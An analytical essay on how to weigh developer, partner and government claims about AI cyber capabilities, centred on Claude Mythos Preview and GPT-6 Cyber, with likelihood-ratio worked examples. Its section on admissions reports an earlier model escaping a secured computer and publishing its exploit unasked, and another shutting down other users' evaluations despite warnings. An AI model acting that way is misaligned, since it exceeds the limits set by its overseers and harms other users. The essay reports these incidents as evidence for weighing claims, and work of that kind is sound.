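Separate evaluators may also share mistakes. AISI wrote Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, for itself and other organisations. It has also done research with Irregular, the security company that tested GPT‑5 for OpenAI. Sharing tools saves effort and makes tests easier to repeat, but two evaluators using the same faulty tool could reach the same wrong result.

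### Proposed remedies

Some proposed remedies aim to combine a partner's access with an outsider's independence. One is to audit developers roughly as accountants audit companies, and to give each conclusion an *assurance level* that indicates how much checking lies behind it. At a low level, an auditor might spend a few days with the model and take the developer's word for the rest. At a high level, the auditor might inspect internal records, repeat important experiments and keep checking as the model changes.

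AISI already grades its tests in a similar way. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in 2024, sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Methods | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days |
| Standard | Adds tailored attempts to bring out the model's abilities, and some work by experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert attacks on the model, sometimes with studies of how much it helps people | Several weeks |

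A worrying result at one tier of testing triggers the next. AISI warned that light tests have low accuracy, so a model that raises no alarm in them may still have problems they missed. If published results were labelled by tier, readers could see whether "no concerns found" came from light or more thorough testing.

An audit could also settle questions that tests can't, such as whether Anthropic's total of more than ten thousand serious flaws is accurate. An auditor with access to the partners' reports could draw a random sample, check how many flaws were real, and find out who had rated them. The partners wouldn't have to publish details that might help attackers.

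The main objection is that auditors need settled standards to audit against. In 2024 AISI thought the science was too young for an independent evaluation to certify a model as safe, and the trouble over cheating suggests that even basic scoring rules are still disputed. An official-looking level could make a poor test seem better than it is. That risk is smaller if the auditor confirms specific facts, such as which checkpoint the developer tested, and leaves the overall verdict to others. Who pays the auditor also matters, as the experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat showed.

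In *embedded assessments*, outside experts work inside the developer for months. They can follow a model through training instead of receiving one checkpoint shortly before launch, and they can ask the staff about unexpected results. Following a model over time might help because a single early test can quickly go out of date, as the improvement between AISI's two tests of Mythos Preview shows. AISI suggested in 2024 that a more sophisticated approach would test models at intervals throughout their development and use.

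Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for months may adopt the developer's views. They also see far more confidential material, which gives the developer more grounds for objecting to what they publish. The exit clause described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* would even let a developer block the findings. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI will therefore be most useful to the public if Apollo's staff can say what they looked at and whether OpenAI made them leave anything out.

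Evaluators can also agree on minimum conditions for calling a test independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has proposed such a standard. A useful standard has to cover who paid for the work, who chose the questions, what access the tester had and who could stop publication. At present readers have to piece this information together from contract excerpts and survey answers, when they can find it at all. If evaluators refused to work on terms below the minimum, a developer would also find it harder to choose the evaluator with the weakest conditions.

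Such a standard can't ensure good work. AISI would presumably meet any reasonable test of independence from OpenAI, but its router was still wrong. A standard also doesn't give anyone access to a model that a developer or government wants to withhold.

### The three sources compared

The table describes typical cases, and individual reports can be much better or worse. XBOW's benchmark, for example, is far more comparable than most partner evidence.

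| | Partner firms | Government institutes | Independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Often months, sometimes with loosened safeguards, on terms the developer sets | Voluntary agreements, often with safeguards off. Tests may last only days, and politics can interrupt them | Usually days or weeks. Some developers also share the model's reasoning and internal information |
| Realism | High when the firm tests its own software or network | Moderate. AISI simulates whole networks, so far without human defenders | Low to moderate, because most use fixed tasks |
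| Comparability | Low. The code, effort and harness differ from firm to firm | High at AISI, until models become too good for the tests | High when the scoring rules are public and the harness stays the same |
| Stake | May invest in the developer, resell its models or sell security products | No product to sell, but national interests and a need for developers' cooperation | No product built on the model, but a need for future access and sometimes payment |
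| Publication | Selective, and the developer may have a veto | Frequent and detailed at AISI, sparse at CAISI | Often detailed, but the developer may review the text first |

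## Weighing partner reports against the developer's own claims

Developers often cite partners, institutes and independent evaluators in their own announcements. In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported several partners' results with Mythos Preview and wrote that they were consistent with what external testers had found, citing AISI, Mozilla, XBOW and the two exploit benchmarks. Some of these organisations had published their own evidence, but readers had only Anthropic's account of what the others had found, so the evidence for wide agreement is weaker than it looks.

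A partner's report corroborates a developer's claim if the partner did its own work, could have got a different result, and would have reported one to readers. If either the partner or the developer is only repeating the other, the report adds little evidence for the claim.

### Tracing a figure to its source

A reader can tell corroboration from repetition by tracing each figure to whoever first published it. AISI published its results in its own report, including the attempts that failed. Mozilla reported the 271 Firefox flaws and also credited other AI models with helping to secure the browser. But the only source for Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs and the tenfold increase in bug-finding is Anthropic's update.

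Later coverage can obscure where a number came from. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* presents the Cloudflare figures as real-world results from Glasswing's partners. It also calls the earlier search of Firefox 148 "comparable" to the later one, a word Anthropic's update doesn't use. The two searches had different staff and harnesses, so calling them comparable strengthens the claim without adding evidence.

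A partner's results are still evidence when the developer reports them, but they are weaker evidence. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that a partner gets a strong result with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Suppose also that the developer would make a weak result look strong 10% of the time, perhaps by counting unchecked findings as bugs. The probability that readers see a strong result is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.82, if the claim is true, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19, if it is false. Even a 10% chance that the developer misrepresents a weak result therefore cuts the likelihood ratio nearly in half, from 8 to 4.3.

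A developer's account of a partner's results is less likely to be wrong when the developer names the partner. Cloudflare could publicly correct a wrong number, and its customers could ask about it. Readers can't question the unnamed bank that Anthropic credits with stopping a fraudulent transfer.

The same test can also appear in both the developer's and the partner's reports. In the April system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network during outside testing. The tester was almost certainly AISI, although the expert time is given as over 10 hours in the card and about 20 in AISI's report. The two documents therefore count as one piece of evidence about the model, but having both lets a reader check Anthropic's summary. The summary holds up well, as it mentions the missing defences and the model's failure in a second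 simulation, of industrial systems.

### The open-source scan

Anthropic's scan of open-source software is developer evidence that outsiders partly checked. By May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 projects. The model flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

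Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws. The rest of the 3,900 was a forecast that assumed the 4,450 unreviewed findings resembled the reviewed ones. Anthropic didn't explain in the update how it chose the 1,752 findings for review. If the choice had been random, the margin of error on the 62.4% confirmation rate would be only about two percentage points. But if Anthropic sent the most convincing findings first, the rest will hold up less often. For example, if they hold up only half as often, the total is about 2,500.

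An earlier forecast shows how this can go wrong. In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that contractors had checked 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. It forecast that, if this held for the remaining findings, they would include over a thousand more critical-severity flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

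The agreement on severity in the earlier 198 reports doesn't seem to have held. Only 69% of the 1,587 real flaws in May's review kept a high or critical rating, which is 20 points lower. The May standard was also easier than exact agreement, because a flaw that dropped from critical to high still passed. With 198 reports the margin of error is about four points, so chance can't explain the gap. The 198 may have included minor flaws that are easier to rate, or the clearest cases may have come first. Carlini and colleagues were open that their estimate of "thousands" depended on the agreement rate holding, but readers who remember only the estimate will miss that condition.

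Later figures on the share of findings that are real are more reassuring. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives 1,726 confirmed findings of all severities in May. At the 90.8% confirmation rate Anthropic then claimed, that implies about 1,900 findings had been reviewed, or 8% of the 23,019. By November, according to Anthropic's dashboard, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 findings, or 17%, and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed. The confirmation rate should have fallen if the firms had been working down a fixed list from best to worst. However, the list grew by about 15,000 findings, and the firms still review the most severe ones first.

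Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate counts bugs as "real" even if they are duplicates or maintainers are unlikely to fix them. Real bugs also aren't always security flaws. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 bugs Anthropic sent Mozilla were true positives, yet Mozilla counted only 22 of them as security flaws.

Anthropic chose the six security firms that did most of the reviewing, and did a small number of reviews itself. In April it described its reviewers as contractors, so it was presumably paying them. Gujarat's factories also chose and paid their auditors, with bad results. But Anthropic has a reason to want strict reviewers, because false reports waste maintainers' time, and some maintainers have already asked it to slow down. The maintainers also see the reports afterwards and can reject them. The firms weren't approving everything, since more than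 a third of the serious ratings weren't upheld.

A bigger problem is that most reports to maintainers now skip this review. Of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported by November, 3,225 went to maintainers without the independent check, so the 94.2% doesn't apply to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that curl's maintainer analysed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

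VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) takes curl's result as a reason to doubt the 94.2% rate. But it links the curl reports to a new scanner that leaves the checking to maintainers, so they are better evidence about unreviewed findings than about that rate. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, also asks how the rate could rise while Anthropic was marking 1,654 entries in its public ledger as duplicates, and suggests that other people had found those flaws first. But Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a second record of a bug that Anthropic had already found.

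The duplicates reduce the count but don't contradict the rate. They make up 22.5% of the ledger's 7,349 entries. If the same share of May's projected 3,900 were duplicates, about 3,000 distinct flaws would remain. In November Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, mainly because of duplicates.

### From 72% to 4.4%

In the system card, Anthropic describes the test in which Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model received crashes in 50 categories that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. It had to choose a bug and write an exploit that copied a secret into another directory, which JavaScript alone can't do. It made five attempts starting from each category, and 181 of the 250 attempts (72.4%) succeeded. In another 29, it gained partial control.

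Almost every success used the same two bugs, whichever category the model started from. Anthropic then removed the crashes from those two bugs and ran the test again. The card gives the results as charts, and the percentages below come from two transcriptions of those charts, *Section 3* and *Firefox 147*. The figures for Mythos Preview in the original test match the counts Carlini and colleagues published.

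| Model | All bugs: partial or full success | All bugs: full success | Without the top two: partial or full success | Without the top two: full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% | 85.2% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% | 7.6% | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4% | About 0% | 12.0% | Not given |

An attempt fully succeeds 72.4% of the time when the model can pick from all the bugs, but only 4.4% of the time when the two most useful bugs are missing. The 181 exploits are therefore mostly repeated attacks on those two bugs. Neither percentage measures the share of Firefox's flaws that the model can exploit. The card comes closer to that by reporting that Mythos Preview used four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

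An attacker needs only one way in and would choose the easiest, so the higher figure is the better guide to what someone with this model could do with a single good bug. The lower figure is more useful for judging how far the skill extends to harder bugs. On those, the model still gained at least partial control in 85% of attempts but rarely finished the exploit. Success rates on a test like this depend heavily on which bugs it includes. Sonnet 4.6 did better without the top two bugs, and Anthropic suspects it had been wasting attempts on them, since it recognised them as promising but failed to exploit them.

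Neither percentage applies directly to somebody browsing the web, because Mozilla had fixed the bugs in Firefox 148 and the test left out the browser's process sandbox and other defences. Carlini and colleagues mention the missing sandbox in a footnote to the 181 exploits, but don't mention the two bugs there. They also claim that the model combined four flaws into a browser exploit that did escape the sandbox. That result is more impressive, but outsiders couldn't examine it because the flaws were unpatched.

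People left out the test conditions as they repeated the result. *Against Credulous AI Hype* quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin as saying that Opus 4.6 could turn a Firefox bug it had identified into an effective attack 1% of the time and "Mythos could do it 72% of the time". This sounds as if Mythos could exploit 72% of bugs in the real browser. The essay is right to call it misleading, although Anthropic itself had published the conditions and the second test.

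Anthropic's September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 still reported results on Firefox 147. By then the fixes had been public for months and could have entered a newer model's training data, so gains on this test may be weaker evidence than they were in April.

### Whether release documents are advertising

*Against Credulous AI Hype* argues that readers should treat model releases and their documentation as advertising, designed mainly to attract customers and investors. Its author suspects that Anthropic may have publicised Mythos Preview before it was ready for release, to build excitement ahead of a share sale. A commenter says the claim that GPT‑2, an early OpenAI model, was too dangerous to release was also a marketing strategy.

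Other commenters reply that companies don't usually advertise by warning that their product is dangerous, or by admitting mistakes that outsiders would struggle to discover. One of them adds that Anthropic would be "found out very quickly" if it hadn't found serious flaws in every major browser and operating system. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi only partly accepts the comparison with GPT‑2. OpenAI held that model back out of general caution and it proved harmless, whereas Anthropic specifically feared that attackers would get working exploits for nearly all important software.

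How quickly a false claim would be exposed depends on the claim. Anthropic promised to reveal the findings behind its published hashes within 135 days of reporting them, but Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hashed document could be empty. In June, VulnCheck noticed that Anthropic's new ledger left out the only CVE named in the April research. The ledger now includes it, but for months readers could not check most of what Anthropic had claimed.

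Anthropic is unlikely to have invented thousands of flaws, because it could be found out. A share offering increases the reward for exaggerating, but it also makes an outright lie riskier, because investors who lose money can sue. A company can still choose its most flattering true number. Nothing in the Firefox result was false, and Anthropic risked little by publicising the 181 exploits more than the four bugs. A sensible reader would believe most of the specific facts in a release document and treat the emphasis and adjectives as advertising.

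Critics' numbers need the same care. VulnCheck attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic and finds that attackers have exploited only two, which it treats as evidence against the warnings of danger. But there would also be few attacks if defenders found and fixed the flaws first, so the low number is consistent with either a successful programme or an exaggerated threat.

### Admissions and who they put off

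A statement against the speaker's interest usually deserves extra weight, because people seldom say things that harm them unless those things are true. Courts apply a version of this rule to second-hand evidence. The rule needs adjusting for AI developers, because a warning that a model is dangerous can also promote it. For example, a bank that reads that a model can break into any browser has a reason to want that model for its own defense.

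The system card for Mythos Preview includes some admissions that also advertise the model's skill and some that don't. In one test, a simulated user told an earlier version to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher. It succeeded, then posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked. This is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it also shows how skilled the model is. In another incident, a researcher asked an earlier version to stop one evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations belonging to every other user, despite warnings to be careful. This failure is more mundane, and reading about it would not make any customer want the model more.

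Suppose, for illustration, that a developer would say its model is dangerously good at hacking with probability 0.9 if that were true and 0.45 if it were not. The warning then has a likelihood ratio of only 2. If the developer would report the shutdown with probability 0.3 if it happened and 0.01 if it didn't, that report has a likelihood ratio of 30. The weight of an admission depends on whether it would put off the people the developer wants to attract.

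By this test, some of the most believable statements in Anthropic's documents are about what the model couldn't do. It failed to find any new exploit in a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, it found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it couldn't exploit any of them. Anthropic also admits that it didn't know how much risk earlier versions posed when it first used them internally, which reflects badly on its judgement.

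However, a concession can also help sales. Carlini and colleagues write that companies could probably find many hundreds of flaws by using models already on the market. This makes Mythos Preview seem less special, but it also promotes models that Anthropic sells. The worst incidents in the system card all involved earlier versions, so admitting them did less harm to the reputation of the version partners were receiving.

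An admission is mainly evidence for the thing admitted. Anthropic's honesty about the cancelled evaluations is a modest reason to trust its staff in general, but it doesn't show that 3,900 serious flaws exist. A company could publish a few small embarrassments to make its larger claims more believable.

### When the partner and the developer disagree

If a partner claims more than the developer does, the lower claim is usually the better guide to the model. The developer knows the model best and has a strong incentive to report its successes, so the difference probably comes from the partner's harness, software or enthusiasm. HotHardware relays Anthropic's view that AI can match or beat all but the most elite human testers at finding flaws. Mozilla's Bobby Holley went further, rating Mythos Preview as equal to the world's best researchers. Anthropic's more limited claim is the better one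 to rely on, though Mozilla's account of what its own team achieved can still be accepted.

There is an exception when the developer's tests have become too easy. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the 35 challenges Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles. These puzzles can't show how far the model's abilities exceed what they require, but a partner working on real software might find out. Developers may also understate a danger that could bring regulation or delay a launch.

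When a partner reports less favorable results than the developer, it is usually right about its own software, since it gains little from understating them. Anthropic's omission of XBOW's finding about cost, for example, is no reason to doubt the finding. But if the partner found few flaws in a short trial, that should lower other small teams' expectations more than it lowers estimates of the model's best performance.

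Sometimes the two accounts only appear to conflict. For example, the system card said Mythos Preview couldn't finish an industrial simulation, but a newer checkpoint did. Differences in the version, the unit of counting or the stage of triage may explain a disagreement, so they are worth checking before deciding that either account is wrong. If a real conflict remains, the account with evidence that outsiders can inspect is the better one, whether it comes from the partner or the developer.

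## Two assessments worked through: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber

Outsiders have been able to check claims about Claude Mythos Preview since April, but claims about GPT‑6 Cyber only since November. So only the Mythos Preview assessment can be compared with what happened next, and the assessment of GPT‑6 Cyber has to stay provisional.

### Mythos Preview as it looked in the spring

The first claim to test is that Mythos Preview finds at least three times as many high- or critical-severity flaws in well-tested code as Claude Opus 4.6, given the same harness and budget. The second is that it turns known flaws into working exploits at least three times as often as Opus 4.6. Each claim starts with a probability of 0.3, before any evidence. That figure and the likelihood ratios in the table are illustrative, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the multiplication.

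| Evidence, in order of publication | Finding flaws: at face value | Finding flaws: discounted | Building exploits: at face value | Building exploits: discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.5 | 1.2 | 9 | 5.2 |
| AISI | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mozilla | 3 | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |
| curl | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Cloudflare | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| All five multiplied | 4.9 | 2.0 | 36 | 13.5 |
| New probability, starting from 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

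In April, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws. A company with a large computing budget could have said the same of a model only slightly better than Opus 4.6, so the likelihood ratio for this result is 1.5 (0.9 divided by 0.6). Anthropic's Firefox exploit test is much stronger evidence because both models attempted the same task, and Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits while Opus 4.6 produced two. A gap that large might have a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, which gives a ratio of 9. But Anthropic ran many tests and chose which to publicise. Treating each result as the better of two reduces the ratios to 1.2 and 5.2.

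AISI published its failed attempts along with its successes, so readers don't need to discount its success ratios. Taking over a simulated network is more closely related to building exploits than to finding unknown flaws in source code.

Mozilla's twelvefold increase might have a probability of 0.6 if the first claim is true and still 0.2 if it is false, because Mozilla's harness had also improved. Perhaps three early partners had public code and usually published their fixes, and readers would have heard most about the one with the best count. This selection reduces the likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.9. Mozilla rarely writes exploits, so its count is not evidence for or against the second claim.

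The curl scan found one minor flaw, which is weak evidence against the first claim because nobody knows how many severe flaws remained in curl. Cloudflare saw other models find many of the same bugs but stop before building exploits, although those models may have refused to build them. Readers got Cloudflare's bug count from Anthropic, and partners shared instructions for using the model. The discounted figures assume a 50% chance that Cloudflare's report only repeats Anthropic's.

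Suppose a sceptic halves every favourable ratio but leaves the curl ratio unchanged. Halving 1.2 would turn weakly favourable evidence into unfavourable evidence, so the sceptic lowers it only to 1. The probability of the exploit claim then falls from 0.85 to 0.53, still well above its prior. The probability of the finding claim falls from 0.46 to 0.20, below its prior, because the curl ratio is the only one that still affects it.

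The claim about finding flaws is weakly supported because it compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, and none of these five sources ran Opus 4.6 under the same conditions. A more modest claim, that Mythos Preview can find large numbers of real flaws in heavily tested code, was close to certain once Mozilla had shipped the fixes.

Better evidence for the exploit claim came in May, when Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by 157 exploits to 15 on the ExploitGym benchmark. A likelihood ratio of 10 raises the claim's probability from 0.85 to 0.98. Even the sceptic, using a ratio of 5, would go from 0.53 to 0.85.

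AISI's set of isolated expert-level tasks could not settle the question. Mythos Preview averaged 68.6% on them and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 48.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. No model could triple a score of 48.6%, so a model three times as good at harder work would score much the same as one that wasn't.

### Patches and public records

By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software, and 65 of the 75 had public advisories. This 14% patch rate is almost useless for judging the model, because many of the reports were still inside the usual 90-day window and few patches were likely by then, whether or not the flaws were serious. Companies that ran the public model Opus 4.7 on their own code had meanwhile patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This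 suggests that the volunteers who maintain open-source projects were short of time, as several of them told Anthropic.

As many as 175 of the 530 flaws counted as severe may have been rated only by the model, because some maintainers asked Anthropic for findings without waiting for a human review. If reviewers agreed with those ratings as often as they did in Anthropic's wider scan, about 66 of the 175 would not count as severe.

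Anthropic also said that a severe flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Most of the flaws were still unpatched in May, and if the average covers only patched flaws, it leaves out those that take longer to fix.

In mid-April, VulnCheck found 40 CVE records that credited Anthropic's researchers, and by November it had attributed 442 to the company. These records are good evidence that Anthropic's scans found hundreds of real flaws, because outsiders can examine each public entry. One of them, CVE-2026-5194, is in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. However, 442 equals only about 9% of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by November. The true share of useful reports is probably higher, because maintainers can fix a flaw without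 a CVE, but CVE records can't show how much higher.

Mozilla's records have become easier to check. In the spring it still bundled flaws together, and OpenNET's *Обновления Firefox 150.0.1 и Chrome 147.0.7727.137 с устранением критических уязвимостей* lists 19 under a single CVE in one small update. By October, Mozilla was giving each memory flaw that its staff found a separate entry, as Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* explains. The change makes raw comparisons misleading. Firefox 150 had 41 entries and Firefox 159 had 167, which looks like a fourfold increase. If Mozilla had listed every bug separately in April, Firefox 150 would have had about 354 entries, so the number actually fell by more than half. (Mozilla now releases a version every two weeks, so each has less time to collect fixes.)

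But Mozilla is still fixing many security flaws in Firefox. Firefox 160 had over 100 security fixes and Firefox 161 had 110, according to Mynavi News' *「Firefox 160」を試す* (2026) and *「Firefox 161」を試す* (2026). Together with Firefox 159, that makes at least 377 in three releases between October 27 and November 24, not far below the 423 that Mozilla fixed in April. Some of these flaws will be in new code, but Mythos Preview very likely missed others. The title of Mozilla's April announcement, *The zero-days are numbered*, implied fewer remaining flaws than Mozilla has fixed so far.

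### What later models showed

Anthropic predicted in May that other companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. GPT‑5.5 had already matched it in AISI's network simulation and scored slightly higher on the expert tasks (71.4%), though the difference was within the margin of error. Thomas's *Firefox* reports that by late October, Epoch AI had used the open model GLM 5.3 to compromise six versions of Firefox by combining several flaws, one of them previously unknown. GLM 5.3 worked from information available when each version came out, including clues in the patches, so the task differed from Anthropic's test in April, but the result supports the warning that such skills would spread quickly.

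Anthropic began releasing models of the same class in June. Mythos 5's actions against real people during AISI's tests suggest that the danger extends beyond simulations, but Mythos 5 is a newer model, so its behaviour is weak evidence about what Mythos Preview could do in April.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes GPT‑6 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Astra as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. This is probably true, but AISI hadn't run Mythos Preview on Zero Energy, the harder simulation that the Astra models solved, so the comparison depends on the two simulations differing in difficulty as much as AISI believes.

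Mozilla's count has held up best of the early reports, and Mozilla answered doubts about severity with its May breakdown. In July, Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) repeated that testing with Mythos had uncovered hundreds of flaws, but this was the same work and adds no weight. AISI's finding that the model could take over a weakly defended network also stands, since a later version did better. The finding that it led the public models of the time in building exploits stands too, although the lead lasted only months.

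Anthropic lowered its forecasts of the number of severe flaws in open-source software because reviewers upheld fewer of the model's severity ratings than expected from the April sample, and because many entries in the public ledger turned out to be duplicates.

Three of the most quoted figures from the spring still can't be checked: the ten thousand severe flaws that partners found, Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs and the tenfold increase in bug-finding. Nobody has shown that they are wrong, but the evidence for them is no better than it was in May, half a year ago.

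### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6 Cyber

When OpenAI announced GPT‑6 Cyber on November 5, it reported two main results. Its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

All 948 Linux exploits let somebody with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it (*root* access). Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) points out that they don't by themselves let an attacker in from the internet.

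Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how OpenAI arrived at that number. One group of AI agents selected the 7% of the kernel's code that mattered for security and that ordinary users could reach. A second group searched it for flaws. Others tried to trigger each suspected flaw on an isolated virtual machine and then to build exploits with the protections of a normal Linux distribution switched on. The run cost about $1.2 million.

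| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws that the agents reproduced | 1,724 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |
| Of these, previously unknown | 588 |

Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* explains that OpenAI reduced 1,169 exploits to 948 distinct flaws by grouping exploits that the same patch would fix. The agents also wrote the patches, so the total depends partly on their judgement. It will fall if maintainers find that one fix removes more than one of the flaws counted as distinct.

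The last step matters most for judging what the model added. When OpenAI finished its analysis after ten days, developers had already patched 61 of the flaws in the main version of Linux and were publicly discussing 299 more. Subtracting both from 948 leaves exactly 588, so OpenAI presumably defines "previously unknown" this way. Patches for 43 flaws were also in preparation. These flaws either overlap with the 299 or are among the 588, in which case somebody already knew about them.

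The 360 known flaws are better confirmed than the 588 new ones, because other people had apparently found them too. Such overlaps are now common. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* reports that in May, Torvalds, Linux's creator, complained that researchers were running the same AI tools on the same code and flooding the kernel's security list with duplicates. The list had received two or three reports a week two years earlier, and five to ten a day by March. So the fact that a flaw was new to the public in October doesn't mean that only GPT‑6 Cyber could have found it.

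In an early run, OpenAI's agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had gained root access through an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. Those 20 did compromise the machines, but counting them as exploits of the assigned flaws would have been wrong. OpenAI then added an independent check. Disclosing the error makes the final count more believable, because a company that wanted only a large number could have left it out.

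The number of exploits also depends on the target. On an adapted version of kernelCTF, Google's hardened kernel for a bug bounty programme, the same system produced 21 root exploits for about $33,000. That is far fewer than 948, and a better guide for an organisation that runs a stripped-down and hardened system. It is still impressive, because the programme had accepted only 26 such exploits in total in 2026.

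### What others have confirmed

The Firefox result has the best outside support. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, said in OpenAI's announcement that the model had found unknown high-severity flaws "even after further hardening with multiple generations of frontier models". Mozilla had already searched this code with Mythos Preview and other models, so the count doesn't just reflect what a first AI scan would find.

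Mozilla's advisories confirm part of the count. Tamindir reports that the Firefox 159 advisory credits OpenAI with 41 of its 167 entries, all rated high. KultureGeek's *Firefox 159 est disponible pour corriger 167 failles de sécurité* also gives the figure of 41. The Firefox 158 advisory credits an OpenAI researcher with nine more, for a total of 50. Hardwareluxx reports that Mozilla had fixed over 60 by the announcement, and ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* says that Mozilla has since fixed them all.

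The credits Tamindir describes don't mention GPT‑6 Cyber. In Firefox 159, 34 of them name Codex Security, an OpenAI scanning agent available to customers since March, and the other seven name the researcher. The records therefore show that OpenAI reported serious flaws, but not which model found them.

According to the advisory, 13 of the flaws in Firefox 159 could help an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. Mozilla's staff found 12 of them, an independent researcher found the other, and OpenAI reported none. Mozilla's staff reported 102 of the 167 flaws overall, so other people and tools still had many to find.

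There is less confirmation from Linux developers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI had sent the developers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, about a third as many as the 948. On November 8, Torvalds wrote that a recent release contained "various AI fixes" and that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". He was talking about AI-assisted work in general, not assessing OpenAI's batch specifically.

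According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines*, the kernel project's own definition of a vulnerability excludes problems that need excessive privileges, unrealistic conditions, experimental code or an impractical number of attempts. OpenAI's exploits start from an ordinary account on a standard desktop system, so many of the 948 should qualify. But the maintainers will decide, and some of the flaws may need unusual settings or a great many attempts.

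Some coverage made the confirmation sound complete. The Vanguard USA relays a CyberScoop report that the owners had patched all the flaws, which can't be right for Linux, since OpenAI was still sending its findings to maintainers. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* was more sceptical, comparing OpenAI's research post to "guerilla marketing" for an unnamed model. OpenAI did announce GPT‑6 Cyber the next day, so the suspicion was fair, but it doesn't affect whether the exploits work.

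OpenAI also named Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and a company called Calif as users in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, but gave no results from them. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can also build OpenAI's cyber models into products they sell, according to Fame Systems' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber and Expands Its Daybreak Security Program* (2026). Their use of the model deserves a likelihood ratio of about 1, since they would probably try any new model OpenAI offered them.

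### How much better the model is

OpenAI's best comparison is between GPT‑6 Cyber and GPT‑5.6 Sol, which used the same tools. Sol built exploits for 166 Linux flaws and GPT‑6 Cyber for 948, or 5.7 times as many. Sol ran in July, and Infobae notes that developers then spent three months strengthening the code, which should have made GPT‑6 Cyber's search harder.

However, "the same tools" doesn't guarantee the same budget. It also matters whether Sol's safeguards were off, because Sol refuses almost all advanced security work with Daybreak Blue access.

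The improvement on ExploitGym was much smaller. GPT‑6 Cyber scored 48.5%, GPT‑6 Astra 42.4% and GPT‑5.6‑Cyber 32.1%, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. Most of the gain over GPT‑5.6‑Cyber was therefore already in Astra, the general model that OpenAI trained further to make GPT‑6 Cyber. Mythos Preview solved about 17% of the tasks in May, but under a different harness, so these scores don't show that GPT‑6 Cyber is nearly three times as good.

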